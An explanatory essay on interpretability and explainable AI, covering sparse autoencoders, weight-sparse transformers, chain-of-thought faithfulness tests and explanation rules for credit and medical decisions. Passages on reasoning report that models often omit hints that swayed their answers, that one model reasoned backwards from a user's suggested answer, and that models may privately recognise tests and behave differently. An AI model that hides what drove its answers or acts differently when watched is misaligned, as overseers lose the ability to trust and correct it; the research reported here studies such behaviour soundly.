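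Explanation methods also do poorly on tests with a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as some heat maps do. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and a specific alternative to test it against. The California experiment meets part of this standard, because a model that had only memorised the answer would probably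 not have switched to "Sacramento".

### Were the neurons mixed in the first place?

Sparse autoencoders are a remedy for neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who was among the first to describe superposition in image networks, now argues that most neurons don't need it. In this account, a neuron usually starts with one job and picks up related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated concepts.

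In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons' "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In a 2023 automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Some of the difference comes from better tools, and some from definitions. Cammarata acknowledges that the new estimate depends on how much weak activity one ignores and on what counts as a single job.

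In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more formally on a related model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity on each run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on strong activity, which is also the easiest to describe. AI agents then experimented with each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random passage with 95 percent accuracy.

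Distinguishing a passage about Colorado from a random one is fairly easy, so that figure is weak evidence that the descriptions capture fine detail. A stricter test was to switch a neuron off and replace its activity, word by word, with what its description predicted. For strong activity, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

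If these results hold up, researchers can study a network's own parts instead of an imperfect imitation of it, and the error terms would no longer be needed. They would still have to explain how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer. The hidden units of the family-tree network from the 1980s were also readable, but understanding each one was only a first step toward explaining the whole network.

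### What readable weights cost

OpenAI researchers took another approach and made the network itself simpler. Their experiment is the most direct measurement so far of how much performance a language model loses when it is made easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, down to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it hard for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

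To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed limit. They removed a part by freezing its activity at its average value. The measure of readability was the number of connections left in the circuit.

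The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall error in predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and the researchers could describe all of it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

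A circuit for nested lists was a better test of understanding, because researchers could use it to predict an unexpected mistake instead of just judging whether the explanation looked sensible. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens only 0.01. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

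The price was high:

- *Ability*: with the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse.
- *Computing*: sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. A model that would normally take a day to train could take nearly three years.
- *Scale*: the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. Leading models are many thousands of times larger.

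Enlarging the network without adding non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its readability, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. But Gao and colleagues expect that such networks will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and that nobody will be able to build a leading model this way. A company would have to pay hundreds of times more for a readable network that matches the ability of an ordinary one that is tiny by current standards. That is a far larger increase in cost than readable models usually bring on tabular data.

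The sparse models were also only partly readable. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They could only partly follow the one that tracks a variable's type. In more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, found that many single weights in sparse models have an explanation of their own, far more than in an ordinary model.

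Sparse models may also help explain existing ones. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they altered the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They suggest using this method to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a whole model.

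### A model's own account of its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which a random forest cannot do. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. It is easy to read and takes no extra work to obtain, but it is more output from the same network and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet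 mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time, so a single figure for how faithful a model's reasoning is can be misleading. Another study in the same review found that three reasoning models were considerably more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints in which the user suggests an answer.

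Researchers have also changed the written reasoning, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, to see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer whatever the text says, the text cannot have produced it. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), early experiments of both kinds showed that the written reasoning is often a justification after the fact. The same paper reports Mirtaheri and Belkin's finding that a probe of the model's internal activity, taken before it wrote any reasoning, could predict whether it would use a hint. The probe did this as well as another language model that read the whole chain of thought.

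Circuit tracing can sometimes show how this happens. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot compute such a cosine directly. Its written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8 (the true value, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755) and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps changed to lead to that one. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation it described, and a wrong suggestion did not change its answer.

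A reader could not tell from the text alone which of the two accounts was true. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to tell them apart automatically in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They translate the model's activity at each layer into words, follow how ideas appear and move between layers, and train a classifier on these traces to recognise unfaithful reasoning.

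Hint experiments only cover influences that the researchers planted. They show that a model's failure to mention an influence in its written reasoning is weak evidence that there was none. They do not show that written reasoning is useless, since a model may have to write down some of the steps it needs to solve a hard problem. How long that will remain true is uncertain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

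### Reading the largest models

As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers have more need to read internal activity directly. In 2026 they developed methods that do this on the largest models, including one that translates activity into ordinary sentences. In the *natural language autoencoders* of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), one copy of the language model describes a piece of activity, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, but uses a paragraph of text instead of a list of features. Researchers developed it because experts still had to interpret the output of earlier tools (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

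Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases, the descriptions showed that the model's activity represented the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this happened on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known programming set. This matters because a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

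The training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activity, not for being true. According to the same commentary, the descriptions can contain false statements and depend on which layer the researchers choose, so a finding needs support from another method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies this way.

Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses slopes to measure how small changes in a middle layer affect later activity. It averages these slopes over many positions in many texts and uses the average to translate the layer's activity into a list of concepts. An average can mislead when the slopes vary, as the formula with the product term showed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contributed mostly noise. They sorted the activity into groups, computed separate slopes for each group and gave little weight to the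 noisy ones. The improved lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

These tools can detect a concept in a large model's activity, and intervening on that concept can then show whether it affected the answer. This is enough to investigate a particular incident or to watch for a known kind of misbehaviour. None of the tools fully explains how a large model produced even one long answer, and none can rule out a hidden goal, because a search could miss it.

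The two best-known research teams in the field have changed their plans accordingly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, towards catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its reasoning and finding its causes.

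## Decisions about people

Researchers can learn a good deal from a network they only partly understand, but people who use, oversee or are affected by a model's decisions usually have narrower questions. One explanation is unlikely to answer all of them. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know whether the bank had its facts right and what would change its decision. A doctor needs to know when to overrule a prediction. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts the model never received, and a regulator wants to know whether the model relies on race or a proxy for it.

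### Why an explained black box may not be enough

Rudin argues that explaining a black box is not enough for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. TREPAN's tree, for example, disagreed with the network on 6 percent of the heart patients.

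Even an explanation that predicts a model's output well can give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a secret tool that US courts use. The linear model gave weight to race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could have helped the linear model approximate nonlinear effects of age and criminal history that it couldn't represent directly.

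This argument counts against explanations that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't rule out short statements that are exactly true. For example, "You would have got this loan with €2,000 more income" can be correct for a black box, although it leaves out nearly everything else about the model.

Rudin's other objections are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries and the mistakes are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. For a rule that uses only age, sex and number of earlier offences, the chance is about 3 percent. A defendant can check three facts and redo the calculation, but is unlikely to notice that one of 130 entries is wrong and raised the score. The defendant may spend longer in prison because of the mistake, while the company that sold the formula loses nothing.

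COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges are supposed to account for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Publishing the list of inputs would solve that problem for any kind of model. But judges still wouldn't know how much to add to the score for a more serious crime. With a scorecard, they could compare the seriousness of the crime with other facts and the points given for them.

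Rudin proposes two rules. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The ban would not settle the hardest cases, in which the black box is slightly more accurate, but the reporting rule would at least show how large the difference is. Training a few readable models on a table of data also takes little effort.

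### The case for testing first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. His starting point, as *“Just” accuracy?* recounts, is that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

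London concludes that regulators should approve a model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for a specific illness, after comparing it with existing care. Generally preferring simpler models would lead to more missed diagnoses whenever those models are less accurate.

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk is a good test of this position. London answers that nobody had validated the model for deciding who should get care. That is correct, and a trial could have revealed the danger, but possibly only after hospitals had sent some asthmatic patients home. Doctors who could read the model found the problem without putting anyone at risk.

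The comparison with drugs is also weaker when a decision divides something scarce. A patient taking lithium mainly wants it to work, but someone turned down for a transplant also wants to know whether the rule was fair. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness therefore requires explainability. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a similar concern about stopping treatment. Disputes over stopping treatment often arise because doctors have not made clear whether they expect it to fail or are rationing it. A black box is poorly suited to settling that question, although the article accepts that a more accurate prediction might make up for this weakness.

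Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that current explanation methods can justify decisions about individual patients. They think the methods are unlikely to win doctors' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in individual cases, as others had hoped they would. In a talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases instead. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations and follow up anything odd, while a doctor with one patient has only one explanation and little time.

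*Beware explanations from AI in health care* warns against requiring explanations. Many of the AI devices that US regulators have cleared are black boxes, so in practice such a rule would require post-hoc explanations. Rudin also distrusts post-hoc explanations, but she would replace the black boxes, while these critics would keep them and test them thoroughly. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends a role for explanation methods. Blackman reviews both sides and is persuaded by the case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not by the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

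### What people do with a readable model

Both sides make assumptions about how people use models, and experiments can test these. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used two features for some participants and eight for others, and only some could see the coefficients.

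In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature model. Following the model would have helped, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

Participants then saw an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 above an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this inflated price less than people who could not.

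A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed it. The disadvantage probably arose because people who were busy with the coefficients paid less attention to the apartment.

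The participants were members of the public using one simple model, and experts might do better. The researchers had also invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price. But they had used the model's coefficients to work out which apartments would fool it. Being able to read the model therefore helped the researchers find faults in advance, even though it hindered the participants who used the model case by case.

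Readable models also become harder to use as they grow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's prediction, and then the new prediction after a slight change to the input. Participants made more mistakes as the number of arithmetical or logical operations rose, even though researchers usually consider all of these models interpretable.

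### Explanations for doctors

An AI system for diagnosis may give doctors an answer alone or with an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* and the later *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the two for skin cancer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The skin cancer figures are averages of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on harmless lesions.

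| Task | No AI | AI answer only | AI answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, earlier study | 66.2% | 72.3% | No significant change |
| Skin lesions, later study | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% (gain not significant) |

The model's answer alone improved accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points in the two studies that measured it. Adding an explanation produced a significant gain only in the later skin study, where 34 of the 76 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The wider evidence is weak, since the review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

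Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found the largest benefit in a trial of written explanations, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, now an old model: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more than those who saw only a diagnosis.

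Part of that advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 got 80 percent of the cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this comparison left out the cases where AI help mattered most, and the step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes.

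The form of the explanation also affected how often doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis. When the first diagnosis on the list of five was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63 to 80 percent of the time. They accepted wrong diagnoses 25 to 31 percent of the time when GPT-4 gave an answer alone, and 30 percent when it showed its steps. A hospital therefore needs to test the particular explanation it plans to show its doctors, because more information can make them less critical.

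### One refusal of credit

Suppose a bank uses this invented scorecard and approves anyone with at least 60 points:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under €20,000: 0; from €20,000: 15; from €30,000: 25; from €40,000: 35 |
| Existing debts | Up to €5,000: 20; up to €10,000: 10; more: 0 |
| Missed payments in two years | None: 30; one: 15; more: 0 |

An applicant earns €28,000, owes €6,000 and has missed no payments. That gives 15 + 10 + 30 = 55 points, so the bank refuses the loan.

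If the bank sends an attribution instead of the card, it has to choose a comparison group as the baseline. Because the card only adds up points, each feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the group's average.

| Fact | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Share | Average, approved applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 12 | +3 | 25 | −10 |
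| Debts | 10 | 14 | −4 | 16 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 26 | +4 | 29 | +1 |
| Total | 55 | 52 | +3 | 70 | −15 |

Only debt counts against this person when compared with all applicants, but income is the main problem when compared with approved applicants. The shares support claims about how the applicant differs from a particular group, but they don't show how close the applicant came to approval or what would be enough to get it.

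A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Here, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €2,000 higher. They would then have earned 25 points for income, bringing their total to 65. Repaying €1,000 of debt would also have brought the total to 65, so the bank could just as truthfully give that explanation instead.

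The bank could find both counterfactuals by querying a black box, without publishing it, so they appeal to companies that want to keep their models secret. They also avoid the problem in the impossibility theorems, because they come from running the model on the changed inputs. But each shows only that this model would have approved this applicant with that one change. On this card, an income above €30,000 would also be enough, since more income never loses points. A black box might approve the applicant at €30,000 and refuse at €31,000, so the bank would have to check higher incomes before promising anything about them.

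Rudin objects that the bank doesn't know which change is easiest for the applicant. Repaying €1,000 may be simple for someone with savings and impossible for someone without them, and the difficulty can change while the applicant is trying to follow the advice. Offering several counterfactuals would help, but the bank would still choose which ones to show. The bank may also replace its model before the applicant has saved the money.

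Counterfactuals seem easy to understand. The systematic review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise saw counterfactual images, LIME attributions or another kind of attribution. The counterfactual group scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Trust is only useful if the model is reliable, so these results are evidence about how well the explanations communicate, not about whether the decisions were good.

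The full card gives the applicant more information than either kind of explanation. It shows both ways to reach 60 points, and it shows that the applicant already has the maximum for missed payments. It also makes mistakes easy to find. If the applicant really owes €4,000, they can see that the bank should have given them 20 points for debt and approved the loan. An attribution or a counterfactual would reveal that mistake only if the bank also listed the data it had used.

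A readable model can also be too long to send to every applicant. Rudin suggests a model made of many separate reasons for refusal, each sufficient on its own, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". The bank can then give the applicant one short reason that is exactly right, although fixing that problem won't bring approval if another reason also applies.

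None of these explanations shows that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay, because the card's points may reflect only an association in past loans.

### What the law requires

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. When Rudin wrote in 2018, it was unclear whether that information had to be accurate or complete. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested her credit was good.

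The court held that a company must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, and a company is not excused because its system is complicated. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be enough.

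This does not require a readable model. A bank with a black box could comply by explaining its decisions truthfully, but an explanation taken from a simpler model that works differently would be hard to defend as a description of what the bank did. In the invented case, a single sentence about income would probably be too little, because it would leave out the debts and missed payments that the bank also used. People have a separate right to see the data itself, which helps them find the kind of typing mistake that worries Rudin.

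Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must give information it considers secret to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country may not simply exclude all trade secrets from the right of access.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Companies cannot avoid it just by buying a score from someone else. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that, under an earlier judgment, producing a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. The right would not normally cover a decision by a doctor who weighs a prediction against other evidence.

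Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. It entitles the person affected to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement alone does not determine when people can first rely on it.

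In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how this applies to complicated models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the other, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not choose reasons from the checklist on its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately identify why they had refused someone.

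The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the Act they interpreted remains in force. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), advises companies to document how their policies follow the law itself, and expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to continue. Under the Act, a US lender that refused the applicant with 55 points would still owe them specific reasons. If the lender took those reasons from an attribution, its choice of baseline could determine whether the letter gave the applicant's debts or their income as the reason.
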